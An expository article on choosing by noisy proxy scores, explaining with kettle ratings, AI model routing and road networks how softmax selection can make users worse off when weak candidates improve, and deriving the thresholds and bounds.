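# Can improving every candidate lower the value of the one chosen? Selection by noisy proxy scores

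## True quality, noisy scores and achieved value

Selection by a noisy proxy means choosing one of several candidates using a score that measures each candidate's worth imperfectly. Shoppers do it with star ratings, employers do it with interview marks, and a computer program does it when it keeps the answer with the highest predicted score. Improving every candidate usually improves the choice. Under some conditions, though, the chosen candidate is worse on average after every candidate has improved, because the weak candidates have become easier to mistake for the strong ones. Whether this happens, and how large the loss is, depends on the errors in the scores.

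A shopper choosing between two kettles on a retailer's website might buy the one with the higher average rating. One of the kettles really is better, but the ratings track quality only loosely. *Navigating by the stars*, a 2016 article by de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, compared user ratings with Consumer Reports magazine's test scores for 1,272 products in 120 categories. The ratings and test scores did not converge, and many of the user averages were based on too few reviews. According to de Langhe, in a press release on the study (CU Boulder, 2016), the item with the higher Amazon rating performs better in objective tests only 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

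Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, called the low correlation unsurprising. An article in The Conversation adds that reviewers may weigh looks, popularity and emotional benefits, which laboratory tests leave out. If our shopper cares how a kettle looks on the counter, part of the difference between its rating and its test result is not error. True quality therefore has to mean what the kettle is worth to the person choosing it, for whatever reasons.

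### The quantities

Write u_i for the true quality of candidate i and s_i for its proxy score, the number that the selector sees. The error ε_i is the difference between them:

s_i = u_i + ε_i

The selector takes the candidate with the highest score. Another batch of reviewers would have produced other errors and perhaps another winner, so the interesting quantity is an average over the errors. If p_i is the probability that candidate i comes out on top, the achieved value is

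V = Σ p_i u_i

that is, the expected true quality of whatever the selector picks. The average runs over true qualities and not over scores, since the winner's score overstates its quality on average even when every score is unbiased (the optimiser's curse). The expected loss is the true quality of the best candidate minus V.

With two candidates, the gap Δ is the difference in true quality between the better and the worse, and the expected loss is simply Δ times the probability of picking the worse one. Suppose the kettles are worth 8 and 6 on the shopper's own scale, so that Δ = 2. If she picks the better one 57 percent of the time, V is 7.14. Tossing a coin would have given her 7 and perfect knowledge 8, so the ratings have earned her very little. (The 57 percent is an average over pairs with large and small gaps, so the sum only shows how the definitions work.)

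Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, use the same measure for people who choose among AI models, weighting each model's value by the probability that the user picks it. They also treat the noise as error in the decision, so a user who picks the worse model by mistake gets only that model's value, with nothing added for personal preference.

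### Why Gumbel errors give softmax selection

To find the probabilities p_i one has to assume something about the errors. A convenient assumption is that they are independent draws from one Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with the longer tail on the high side, which statisticians use for maxima and rare events. Its width depends on a single number, the noise scale τ; the standard deviation is about 1.28τ. The mean is about 0.58τ instead of zero, but that lifts every score alike and cannot change which one is highest. Under this assumption

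p_i = exp(u_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/τ)

This is softmax selection. Other literatures know it as logit, Boltzmann or Bradley-Terry-Luce choice.

The softmax formula can be explained as a race between random arrivals. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a scientific poster visited at random moments by 8 students and 2 professors per hour. Each group's probability of arriving first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates, so the first visitor is a student with probability 8/(8+2), or 0.8. Scores can be treated the same way by converting each one into a waiting time, exp(−s_i/τ), which makes the highest score the shortest wait. If the error is Gumbel with scale τ, this waiting time behaves like the wait for a random arrival with rate exp(u_i/τ), and dividing that rate by the sum of the rates gives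 the softmax formula. *ExpBoN* (2026), which concerns the choice among a language model's answers, derives the same formula by fixing the winner's score, multiplying the probabilities that each rival falls below it, and integrating over all possible winning scores.

According to *Logit*, a chapter of Train's textbook on discrete choice (2003), Luce first derived the formula in 1959 from the axiom that the odds between two options should not depend on which other options are present. Marley later showed that Gumbel errors lead to the formula, and McFadden showed in 1974 that the formula requires Gumbel errors.

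For the two kettles the noise scale does the following.

| Noise scale τ | Chance of picking the better kettle | Achieved value | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | over 99.9% | 8.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 7.76 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 73% | 7.46 | 0.54 |
| 7.1 | 57% | 7.14 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 51% | 7.02 | 0.98 |

As τ approaches zero, the selector always takes the best candidate, and V approaches the highest true quality. As τ grows without limit, the choice becomes random, and V approaches the average true quality. Both limits rise when every true quality rises, so improving every candidate could lower V only at intermediate values of τ.

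*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) notes that no such formula exists for normally distributed errors. However, in *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage*, Ragain, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2018) see very little practical difference between the two error curves in models of choice. This is reassuring for ordinary comparisons, but less so for rare, very large errors, where the curves differ most. Huijben and colleagues point out that the probabilities also have no closed expression when the noise scales are unequal.

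The errors in different candidates' scores may also not be independent. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) fits a multiplier to votes between related models on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two chatbots. The gap between two versions of one model counts 1.37 times as much as in the plain formula, and the gap between two sizes counts 1.26 times as much. We would expect multipliers above 1 if related models share part of their error, because the shared part cancels when voters compare them. The scores of two kettles from one well-liked brand would share error in a similar way.

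### What it means to improve every candidate

Every candidate improves if each one's true quality rises, though not necessarily by the same amount. A selection rule is non-monotone if achieved value can fall even when no candidate's true quality falls.

Equal improvements are harmless as long as the errors do not depend on quality. If the true quality of both kettles rises by one point and the errors stay the same, both scores rise by one point. The same kettle wins whatever the errors are, and it is one point better, so achieved value rises by exactly one point, from 7.76 to 8.76 if τ is 1. The errors need not be Gumbel or independent of each other. Star ratings can violate the condition that errors do not depend on quality, because they stop at five. If two very good kettles both improve, their ratings may both end up close to five, making them harder for the shopper to tell apart.

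Improving all candidates in proportion does no harm under softmax selection either. If the kettles' worth doubles to 16 and 12 with τ still at 1, V rises to 15.93, slightly more than double its earlier value, because the gap between the kettles widens while the noise stays the same. V might fall when weak candidates gain more than strong ones and the gap narrows.

Any improvement of every candidate can be split into a gain they all share and the extra gains that only some receive. Suppose the better kettle gains 0.01 and the worse one gains 1.01. The shared gain of 0.01 raises achieved value by 0.01 and has no other effect. The worse kettle alone then gains one more point. If that extra point lowers achieved value by more than 0.01, improving both kettles has left the shopper worse off.

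### Harder selection, more candidates, better scores

It is easy to run this question together with others that also concern noisy selection, and the answers differ.

A selector can select harder without changing any candidate, for instance by taking the top score out of a hundred draws from the same source instead of ten. The effect on a given property of the winner depends on how that property varies with the score. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) analyzes this for an unwanted trait in a language model's answers. If the trait is more likely in higher-scoring answers, taking the top of more draws makes it more common among the winners, or at least no rarer, and the effect reverses if the trait is less likely in those answers. Harder selection also favors errors in the score more strongly, so true quality rises less than the score does (regressional Goodhart).

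Adding a candidate is different from improving one. Donahue and Raghavan show the distinction with a market that has two models, A and B. If a new model C enters, users choose among three models, but if C replaces B, they still choose between two. Improving a model means replacing it with a better version.

Under softmax selection, a new candidate reduces every existing candidate's probability by the same fraction. The new achieved value is therefore a weighted average of the old achieved value and the new candidate's quality, so it falls whenever that quality is below the old achieved value. At τ = 1, adding a third kettle worth 5 lowers V from 7.76 to 7.65. *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (2022) notes that, in standard economic reasoning, a larger set of options cannot make a consumer worse off. Work on choice overload disputes this, on the ground that people choose worse from larger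 sets. The third kettle lowers V without any such weakening of judgement, since τ is unchanged. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, leaves open whether people's sensitivity to value rises or falls as the menu grows.

Precision can also improve, meaning that the candidates stay the same but their scores contain less error. More reviews per kettle would help, since an average becomes more informative as the number of reviews grows relative to the spread of opinion. A better method of averaging would also help. In *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*, Dai, Jin and colleagues (2018) built an adjusted average for restaurants on Yelp that accounts for differences in reviewers' strictness and accuracy and for changes in restaurants over time. They found that it was much more informative than the plain average.

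Under softmax selection, more precision never lowers achieved value. Helzner, who works with the inverse of τ, shows that the odds between any two candidates move towards the better one as precision rises. A middling candidate can still be chosen more often at first, because it gains more from the worst candidate than it loses to the best. With candidates worth 8, 7 and 2, the middle one is chosen a third of the time under pure noise, 37 percent of the time at τ = 2 and 12 percent at τ = 0.5.

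### Two opposing forces

Improving every candidate can raise the average achieved value, because the selected candidate may be better than it would have been. But if a weak candidate gains more than a strong one, the selector may pick the weak one more often, which lowers the average.

Holding the errors fixed separates the effect of true quality from the effect of noise. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) uses this method for lotteries that rank candidates by noisy scores. When the noise is fixed, raising one candidate's utility can only improve that candidate's rank and worsen the ranks of others.

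The better kettle improves from 8 to 8.01 and the worse one from 6 to 7.01. If 100 shoppers each have their own draw of the errors and τ = 1, about 12 buy the worse kettle both before and after the change, and each gains 1.01 points. About 73 buy the better kettle both times and gain 0.01 points each. The remaining 15 switch from the better kettle at 8 to the worse one at 7.01, losing 0.99 points each. Their losses slightly outweigh everyone else's gains, so achieved value falls from 7.76 to 7.74 although both kettles have improved.

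## Choosing among AI models: an improved weak model lowers users' value

AI models have different strengths, and the one that writes the best code may not be the best at legal reasoning. A user with several models can pick one for each task, or leave the choice to a router, a program that sends each request to the model it predicts will do best. Donahue and Raghavan treat both kinds of choice as softmax selection, made separately for each task. They mainly study which models producers have an incentive to build, but they also found that users can be worse off when a producer replaces a model with a better one.

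Such choices are plausibly noisy. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares routing methods under uniform conditions, found that several recent routers, including commercial ones, do not reliably beat a simple baseline, and that routers still fall well short of an "oracle" that always makes the ideal choice. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (2023) applies the same softmax formula to human users, assuming that they choose among providers with a noisy perception of how well each one's model serves them.

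### One model catches up

Donahue and Raghavan's example has a single task and two models, A worth 5 and B worth 1, with τ = 1. Users pick B only 1.8 percent of the time, and V is 4.93. When B improves to 4, users pick it 27 percent of the time, and V drops to 4.73. The 1.8 percent who would have picked B anyway gain 3 points each, but another 25 percent now pick B instead of A and lose 1 point each.

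If B keeps improving while A stays at 5, V falls and then recovers.

| True quality of B | Chance of picking B | Achieved value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 4.93 |
| 2 | 4.7% | 4.86 |
| 3 | 12% | 4.76 |
| 3.72 | 22% | 4.72 |
| 4 | 27% | 4.73 |
| 4.5 | 38% | 4.81 |
| 4.84 | 46% | 4.93 |
| 5 | 50% | 5.00 |

B has to reach about 4.84 before users are as well off as they were when it was worth 1 and obviously bad.

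Only B improves here, but the average user can still lose value if A improves slightly too. Suppose A goes from 5 to 5.1 while B goes from 1 to 4. The gap is now 1.1, users pick B 25 percent of the time, and V is 5.1 − 1.1 × 0.25, or about 4.83. Both models are better, but the average user gets 0.10 less than before. A would have had to gain about 0.21 for users to break even.

### When a small gain does harm

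Suppose candidate i improves slightly. Users who already pick it get a little more, which raises V at the rate p_i. The probabilities also shift. Under softmax selection p_i grows at the rate p_i(1 − p_i)/τ, and each rival's probability p_j shrinks at the rate p_i p_j/τ. Multiplying each of these changes by the quality of the candidate concerned and adding everything up gives

dV/du_i = p_i (1 + (u_i − V)/τ)

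Donahue and Raghavan derive an equivalent expression in their appendix. The sign depends only on the bracket, so a small improvement lowers V exactly when

u_i < V − τ

A small improvement to a model lowers users' average value, V, only if the model is worth less than V by more than the noise scale, τ. With three models worth 5, 4 and 1 and τ = 1, V is 4.68, so the threshold is 4.68 − 1 = 3.68. The model worth 1 is below the threshold, so improving it slightly hurts users. The second-best model, worth 4, is above it, so a small improvement there helps them.

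With two candidates, the condition becomes a gap of more than 1.278τ. The noise scale τ is hard to observe, but at that gap the selector picks the better candidate 78 percent of the time. A slight improvement in the weaker of two models therefore does harm only if users already choose the stronger one more than 78 percent of the time. If de Langhe's figure of 57 percent is typical, buyers who compare two products by their star ratings are well below that threshold, so improving the weaker product usually helps them. Some pairs may well be past 78 percent, though.

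The harm shrinks again when the gap between the models is very large, because hardly anyone picks the weak one. In a two-task example from Donahue and Raghavan, the weaker model trails by 3.9 points on one task and 2.1 on the other. At the initial rate, each point of improvement in the weaker model lowers users' value V by 0.057 on the first task and 0.095 on the second. Each point of improvement in the stronger model raises V by 1.057 and 1.095, respectively. The two rates on each task add up to 1 because equal gains for both models raise V by the same amount.

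Reputation can increase the loss. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* includes a version of the softmax formula that weights each provider by reputation, so people choose a popular provider more often than its quality alone would justify. Fixed weights leave the threshold at V − τ. However, a weak model with ten times the weight of a strong one draws as many users as ten equally weak models with the strong one's weight, so the potential loss is correspondingly larger (see the bounds below).

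### Gains for every model at once

When all the models improve by small amounts δ_i, the separate effects add up. The change in V is approximately

Σ p_i δ_i + (1/τ) Σ p_i (u_i − V) δ_i

The first sum is the average gain, weighted by how often users choose each model. The second sum is the covariance between quality and gain under the same weights, so the whole expression can be written as

change in V ≈ E_p[δ] + Cov_p(u, δ)/τ

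The covariance is negative when weak models gain more than strong ones, and V falls if Cov_p(u, δ) is below −τ E_p[δ]. For example, if two models are worth 5 and 3, τ = 1, and they gain 0.01 and 0.2 respectively, the average gain is 0.033 and the covariance is −0.040. The predicted change in V is therefore −0.007, close to the exact change of −0.006. Large gains change the probabilities along the way, so one has to apply the formula over many small steps and add up the results, or calculate V directly before and after the gains.

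With only two models, V can fall only if the weak one gains more than eleven times as much as the strong one. If the strong model gains g and the weak one gains h, the gap between them narrows by h − g. Each point of narrowing adds at most 0.0998 points to the expected loss, and this maximum rate occurs at a gap of 2.4τ. V can therefore fall only if 0.0998(h − g) is larger than g, which gives the factor of eleven. This holds for gains of any size and for any τ. In the example with A and B, h is thirty times g.

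This condition is hard to meet, but it quickly becomes easier as the number of models grows, because many weak models can together attract a large share of users even when each attracts very few. If one strong model competes with 999 equal weak ones at a gap of about 7.5τ, V starts to fall once the weak models gain 1.7 times as much as the strong one.

In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) studied data from LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. They found that developers improve more in the categories where they lag behind competitors, while keeping some of their particular strengths. They attribute convergence in performance to diminishing returns, which let laggards catch up quickly. Such gains make the covariance negative, as the effect requires. But they also found that the frontier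 is growing more crowded, and a model within τ of the best one is always above the threshold. Catching up could therefore hurt users while a laggard is far behind and help them once it is close. Votes and usage figures don't show whether the harm or the benefit has been larger.

### How large the fall can be

If no candidate gets worse, the best true quality cannot fall, so V can fall only if the expected loss (the best true quality minus V) grows. V can fall by at most the expected loss after the change, so any upper limit on that loss also limits the fall.

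For two candidates, the expected loss is

Δ / (1 + exp(Δ/τ))

The loss is small when the gap Δ is narrow, because a mistake loses little value, and also when the gap is wide, because mistakes are rare. It peaks where (x − 1)eˣ = 1, with x = Δ/τ, which gives x = 1.278 and a loss of 0.278τ. This worst gap happens to be almost exactly one standard deviation of the Gumbel error. In Donahue and Raghavan's example, the fall of 0.197 is about 70 percent of the maximum.

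With n candidates, one can find the worst case from the derivative above. If the expected loss is as large as it can be, no small change in a weaker candidate can lower V any further, so the derivative is zero for each of them. All of the weaker candidates must then sit at V − τ, exactly on the threshold. Writing L for the expected loss, the gap between them and the best candidate is L + τ. Their combined chance of winning, multiplied by this gap, has to equal L, and this simplifies to

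(L/τ) exp(L/τ) = (n − 1)/e

The Lambert function W solves equations of this form: W(y) is the number w for which w times eʷ equals y. The largest expected loss is therefore

L = τ W((n − 1)/e)

| Number of candidates | Worst gap | Chance of picking the best | Largest expected loss | Simpler limit, τ ln n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.28τ | 78% | 0.28τ | 0.69τ |
| 10 | 2.10τ | 48% | 1.10τ | 2.30τ |
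| 100 | 3.63τ | 28% | 2.63τ | 4.61τ |
| 1,000 | 5.42τ | 18% | 4.42τ | 6.91τ |

The simpler limit in the last column comes from the log-sum, S = τ ln Σ exp(u_i/τ). Taking logarithms in the softmax formula gives τ ln p_i = u_i − S, and averaging this over the selector's choices gives V = S − τH. Here H is the entropy of the choice, −Σ p_i ln p_i, which is largest when the selector picks all candidates equally often, and even then is only ln n. S is at least as large as the best true quality, since the best candidate's term would give that much on its own. The expected loss is therefore at most τH, and so at most τ ln n. (The log-sum itself never falls when a candidate improves. Donahue and Raghavan mention that Small and Rosen's welfare measure of 1981 is monotone for a related reason, in that it counts the noise as part of what the consumer enjoys.)

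The drop in V can come arbitrarily close to the limit. This happens when the weaker candidates start so far behind that the selector almost never picks them, then improve to the worst gap while the best candidate barely improves. With τ = 1, V drops by almost 0.28 points if there are two candidates, and can drop by more than 4 if there are a thousand. For example, if one model is worth 10 and 999 others are worth 0, V is 9.57. If the best model improves to 10.1 and all the others to 4.6, V drops to 5.68.

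The calculation assumes that the errors in the thousand scores are independent. If groups of models share part of their error, there are effectively fewer chances for a weak one to get the highest score, and the fall in value should be smaller. A weak model's reputation can make the fall larger. If the weak model has ten times the weight of its only rival, the largest expected loss is τW(10/e), or 1.16τ, compared with 0.28τ when the weights are equal.

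The limits also grow in proportion to τ, so a selector with very accurate scores has little to lose. But less noise lowers the gap at which an improvement becomes harmful. At low noise, almost any improvement in an inferior model therefore does some harm, though the amount is tiny.

### Other ways of choosing

Donahue and Raghavan asked whether the softmax formula causes the paradox. They point out that similar paradoxes exist elsewhere. An extra bidder can reduce an auction's revenue, and under some voting rules extra votes can make a candidate lose the election.

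They call a selection rule separable if the selector picks each candidate with probability proportional to a weight f(u_i) that depends only on that candidate's quality. f must be differentiable and never decrease, and it must increase somewhere, which excludes purely random choice. Softmax selection is the case f(u) = exp(u/τ). Theorem 7 (numbered as in the February 2026 version) is that no separable rule is monotone.

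The proof repeats the differentiation above for a general f. A small improvement in candidate i turns out to lower V whenever

u_i < V − f(u_i)/f′(u_i)

where f′ is the slope of f. For softmax selection, the ratio f/f′ is simply τ. Now hold a weak candidate at a quality where f is rising, and let its only rival become better and better. The ratio stays the same because it depends only on the weak candidate, while V grows without limit, so V eventually exceeds the point at which improving the weak candidate does harm.

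The argument assumes that a rival's quality has no upper limit. On a bounded scale, such as marks out of ten, a separable rule can be monotone over the whole range. Softmax selection, for example, is monotone on such a scale if τ is larger than the length of the scale, but its choices would then be very noisy.

Picking candidates with probability proportional to their quality is another separable rule. Two models worth 10 and 1 give a V of 9.18, and if the weaker one improves to 2, V falls to 8.67. Under this rule, V can fall even when every model improves by the same amount. For models worth 20, 1 and 1, V is 18.27. Adding one point to each lowers V to 17.96, because this doubles the weight of each weak model and barely changes the weight of the strong one. Equal gains do not lower V under softmax selection.

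Rules that are monotone do exist (Lemma 8). Donahue and Raghavan construct one that amounts to drawing two candidates at random and then choosing between them. If the gap between the two is Δ, the rule picks the worse one with probability

c / (Δ + 2c)

where c is any positive constant. The expected loss within the pair is cΔ/(Δ + 2c), which shrinks whenever the gap narrows. A better weak candidate can therefore only help. With c = 1, the models worth 5 and 1 give a V of 4.33. Raising B to 4 brings V up to 4.67, and raising A to 5.1 as well brings it to 4.75.

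The two rules differ in how quickly mistakes disappear as the gap widens. Under softmax selection, the chance of a mistake shrinks exponentially, much faster than the cost of the mistake grows. A weak candidate at a great distance is harmless, and there is something to lose when it comes closer. Under the pairwise rule, the chance of a mistake shrinks only in proportion to 1/Δ, so distant candidates never become harmless. (Errors of other shapes fall on one side or the other of this line.)

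The pairwise rule is monotone, but it does worse here than softmax selection. With c = 1 it achieves 4.33, while softmax selection at τ = 1 achieves 4.93, and 4.72 at its lowest in the example, when B is at 3.72. The comparison depends on c and τ, but the pairwise rule has another disadvantage when there are many candidates. The best candidate can win only if it is drawn, which has probability 2/n, so with a thousand candidates the rule selects the best one at most 0.2 percent of the time. It is a poor way to choose, and Donahue and Raghavan offer it only as a proof that monotonicity is possible.

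Softmax selection becomes monotone when there is enough noise. By Lemma 10, improving candidate i cannot lower V if τ is larger than the gap between i and the best candidate, because V can never exceed the best true quality and so V − τ lies below u_i. This condition is stricter than necessary. For models worth 5 and 1, it requires τ above 4, but the harm stops at 3.13. For a model worth 1 among rivals worth 1, 3 and 5, it also requires τ above 4, but the harm stops at about 2.6. The guarantee is not a reason to add noise, since more noise by itself lowers the achieved value.

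### New models and better models

Users might want a selection rule under which neither improving a model nor adding one ever makes them worse off. Donahue and Raghavan prove that no rule in a large class can guarantee both (Theorem 13). The class contains rules that meet three conditions: small changes in quality cause only small changes in the probability of selection (continuity), equally good candidates are treated alike, and improving one candidate never makes the selector more likely to pick another.

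The proof starts with a new model that is worse than all the existing ones. If adding a model never lowers V, the rule must never pick this one, because any chance of picking it would lower V. If the new model then improves until it is as good as the next-worst model, which the rule sometimes picks, the two must have equal chances of being picked. The new model's chance has therefore risen from zero to a positive number. Because the rule is continuous, the chance becomes positive while the new model is still the worst, so the improvement lowers V.

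The same steps prove more than the theorem states. Suppose there is one model worth 5, and a new model worth slightly less than 5 enters. If both were worth exactly 5, the rule would have to pick each of them half the time. By continuity, it must pick the slightly worse model almost half the time, so V falls below 5. A continuous rule that treats equals alike can therefore never make every new model harmless, whether or not it is monotone. Of the two assurances, such a rule can give at most monotonicity. Perfect choice gives both, but only because it is not continuous, since a model's chance of selection jumps from zero to one as it overtakes the best.

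A new model can lower users' value even if its total quality across all tasks is higher than any existing model's. In an example of Donahue and Raghavan's, two models are worth 8 and 5 on one task and 5 and 8 on another. A third model, worth 6 on the first task and 8.1 on the second, has a higher total than either. But users who choose a model for each task already get about 7.5 on each at τ = 2, and the third model is worth well below that on the first task. Adding it makes users lose slightly more on the first task than they gain on the second.

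*Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) gives an example with a similar result but a different cause. Adding a third model lowers users' welfare from 0.85 to 0.84, because two competing platforms both switch to the new model and stop serving minority tastes. The loss comes from the platforms' strategies, so more accurate selection by users would not remove it.

### The benchmark experiments

Donahue and Raghavan tested their results on MT-Bench-101, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations scored up to 10. The data cover 17 models and 13 tasks. They left out GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, reasoning that choosing among models is trivial when one or two dominate on nearly every task. They treated the benchmark scores as true qualities and simulated choices with the softmax formula over a range of noise scales, rather than observing selections by people or working routers.

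In one experiment, Donahue and Raghavan calculated whether a small improvement in each model would lower V on each task. The share of cases where it would is low at zero noise and declines towards zero when the noise is large, in line with Lemma 10. Some cases do occur between these extremes, so the spacing of real benchmark scores allows the effect to arise. The calculation assumes that users or routers choose according to the formula, so it cannot test whether they do. The experiment also improves only one model at a time, by a very small amount, so it does not show how often V falls when every model improves.

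As τ shrinks, the threshold V − τ approaches the quality of the best model, so at any sufficiently small noise above zero, every model below the best is in the harmful range. The share of harmful cases can therefore drop only at exactly zero noise, or where the chance of picking a weak model is too small for a computer to distinguish from zero. This share is also a poor guide to the damage, which is greatest at moderate noise and vanishes as τ approaches zero. The omission of the two dominant models also matters, because putting a very strong model back would raise V and therefore the threshold, and more of the remaining models would fall into the harmful range.

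Another experiment looked for the best combination of models among the top ten. Several models together can beat any single one, but the best combination gets smaller as noise increases, until users do best with one model alone. *LLMRouterBench* similarly reports that larger pools of models bring routers diminishing returns compared with careful selection of the pool. Removing weak models is a remedy that does not require a more accurate selector.

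The remaining experiments concern producers' incentives. A model's chance of being picked always rises with its quality, so a producer who wants its model picked as often as possible gains from every improvement, even one that lowers V. Donahue and Raghavan propose rewarding producers by weighted winrate instead, which is the probability that users pick the model multiplied by the value it gives them. To compare the two rewards, they took a market of the three weakest models at τ = 1 and let a new producer distribute 120 points over the 13 tasks, with at most 10 per task.

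A producer maximising plain winrate spreads the points out, putting between 6.06 and 10 on every task. One maximising weighted winrate puts 10 on twelve tasks and 0 on the thirteenth. The best allocation for users is almost the same, except that the new model gives no answer on the thirteenth task. No answer is better for users there because a worthless one still attracts a few of them by mistake, which is the original problem on a small scale.

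Donahue and Raghavan also compared the two rewards for every pair of models, with each producer making a small improvement on the task that its reward favors. On this data set, weighted winrate never led to a worse result for users than plain winrate. In theory it can, but they prove that with two producers and two tasks this happens only if one producer's model is in the harmful range on both tasks. That producer would serve users best by leaving its model unchanged, but neither reward gives it a reason to, because an improvement raises both its winrate and its weighted winrate. They leave it to future work to design a reward for not improving a model in this case.

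## Choosing routes and products: when the random term is taste and when it is error

A user who picks the weaker of two AI models by mistake gets only that model's value. Economists who apply the softmax formula to commuters and shoppers often interpret the random term as taste instead. A driver on the slower of two roads may like the view, and a shopper who buys the lower-rated kettle may prefer its color. The choice probabilities are the same under both interpretations. But if the random term is taste, an improvement makes people better off even when it would lower the achieved value if the term were error.

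### One improved road, two verdicts

Suppose two roads lead into a town, one taking 20 minutes and the other 26. A road's quality is its negative travel time, and τ is 2 minutes. About 4.7 percent of drivers take the slow road, and the mean travel time is 20.28 minutes. If roadworks then cut the slow road's travel time to 23 minutes, 18 percent of drivers take it, and the mean rises to 20.55 minutes.

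Out of 1,000 drivers, 47 take the slow road both before and after the change, and each saves 3 minutes. Another 135 switch to it from the fast road. If they switch by mistake, each loses 3 minutes, and the total losses exceed the total savings by 263 minutes. The slow road's time would have to fall to about 20.7 minutes to bring the mean back to 20.28.

If the random term is taste, the same 135 drivers gain. They like the slow road enough to accept 3 extra minutes but not 6, so the improvement is worth between 0 and 3 minutes to each of them, about 1.2 minutes on average. Nobody loses, and the average gain over all 1,000 drivers is worth 0.31 minutes.

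The log-sum, S = τ ln Σ exp(u_i/τ), gives this gain directly. It equals the expected highest score under Gumbel noise, up to a constant. If the random term is taste, the score is what a person gets from an option, so the log-sum measures welfare. Negated and expressed in minutes, it falls from 19.90 to 19.60. Both figures are below 20 because the average driver's liking for the chosen road makes up for some of the travel time.

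Differentiating the log-sum gives the softmax formula, so

dS/du_i = p_i

This is a case of the Williams-Daly-Zachary theorem. Since a probability cannot be negative, no improvement can lower S. In a 1985 textbook on urban transportation networks, Sheffi states the same property for other error distributions, provided their shape does not change with the quality of the options.

When option i improves slightly, people who already choose it gain the full amount, and those who stay with another option gain nothing. The few who switch were almost indifferent beforehand, so their gain is negligible, and the theorem follows. If the random term is error, however, the switchers only believed they were indifferent, and they lose the true difference in quality. Their losses account for the extra term in the derivative of V, p_i(u_i − V)/τ.

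In the road example, the difference between S and V grows from 0.38 to 0.95 minutes. This difference is the average benefit drivers get from choosing by their own tastes if the random term is taste, or the average amount by which they underestimate the time on their chosen road if the term is error.

The truth may well lie in between. Suppose that a fixed share λ of every random term is taste and the rest is error. Welfare is then (1 − λ)V + λS, and a small improvement in option i lowers it exactly when

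u_i < V − τ/(1 − λ)

When the random term is all error, λ is 0 and the threshold is V − τ, as in the previous section. When half of it is taste, improving an option does harm only if the option trails the average by 2τ. As λ approaches 1, the threshold disappears. In the road example, cutting the slow road from 26 to 23 minutes harms the average driver only if taste makes up less than 46 percent of the random term.

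### Sheffi and Daganzo's paradox

Sheffi and Daganzo described the effect for road networks in 1978, in "Another 'paradox' of traffic flow". Sheffi's textbook illustrates it with two routes that take 4 and 2 units of time. When the slower route improves to 3, the mean travel time rises from 2.238 to 2.269. Sheffi explains that "too many" travelers shift to the improved route even though it is still slower. The AI example in the previous section uses the same calculation, with quality in place of travel time.

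In a second example from the textbook, two routes take 2 units each, and a new road creates a third that takes 2.1. Some drivers take it by mistake, so the mean travel time rises above 2. If the random term is taste, adding an option cannot do harm, because it adds a positive term to the sum inside the logarithm. The third kettle in the first section lowered V, but it raises the log-sum from 8.13 to 8.17.

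Sheffi remarks that drivers interviewed after either change would all report that their travel time had improved. Each driver takes the road that seems fastest, and the time it seems to take has gone down or stayed the same. Detecting the loss would therefore require measured travel times rather than a satisfaction survey.

Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of a Multiplicative Hybrid Route Choice Model in Stochastic Assignment Paradox*, give a threshold gap of 1.28τ for two routes under the softmax formula, the same as for two AI models. They also consider Weibull errors, which grow with the length of the trip. Drivers then choose a route with probability proportional to its travel time raised to the power −β, where a larger β means smaller errors. The condition therefore depends on the ratio of the travel times rather than their difference. With β = 3, the slow route has to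 take about 1.7 times as long as the fast one before improving it does harm.

If β is 1 or less, the paradox cannot occur with two routes. At β = 1 the mean travel time is the harmonic mean of the two times, which falls whenever either time falls. Donahue and Raghavan's theorem on separable rules does not apply here, because travel time cannot go below zero, which puts an upper limit on the quality of a road. Drivers with β this low are also very inaccurate. At β = 1, with roads of 20 and 26 minutes, 43 percent of them would take the slower one.

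### Congestion and Braess's paradox

Braess's 1968 paper, published in English as *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning*, describes a better-known paradox in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer even though all drivers know the travel times. This paradox depends on congestion.

Yao, Cheng and colleagues use a network of this kind in *Traffic Assignment Paradox Incorporating Congestion and Stochastic Perceived Error Simultaneously*. Each of its two routes has one stretch that always takes 15 units of time and one that takes 0.01 units for every car on it. If 1,000 drivers split evenly, every trip takes 20 units. A new link that takes 7.5 units then joins the two traffic-dependent stretches into a third route. In equilibrium, when no driver can save time by changing routes, 500 drivers use the new route, the traffic-dependent stretches carry 750 cars each, and every trip takes 22.5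 units.

The loss in this example arises because drivers ignore the delay they cause to others, not because anyone makes a mistake. In Sheffi and Daganzo's paradox, by contrast, travel times do not depend on the number of cars, so drivers do not delay each other. The loss comes entirely from drivers misperceiving travel times.

Real roads may have both problems. Yao and colleagues report that Sheffi and Daganzo had ruled out any rise in the average perceived cost when travel times are fixed. But in the congested network that Yao and colleagues study, improving the new link can raise even the perceived cost. The log-sum guarantee that improvements are harmless therefore holds only if one person's choice does not affect what others get. Yao and colleagues also discuss an "information paradox", in which smaller perception errors make the average trip longer. This also requires congestion, because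 more precision never lowers the achieved value under softmax selection with fixed qualities.

### From bridge tolls to the log-sum

The log-sum grew out of an older measure of consumers' gains. McFadden (2017), in *Foundations of Welfare Economics and Product Market Applications*, traces that measure to Jules Dupuit's 1844 discussion of a bridge toll. When the toll falls, people who already cross save the whole reduction, while each new user gains only the part of it beyond what was needed to attract them. These gains add up to the area beside the demand curve between the old and the new toll. Dupuit's measure is exact if an extra unit of money is worth the same to a person at every income.

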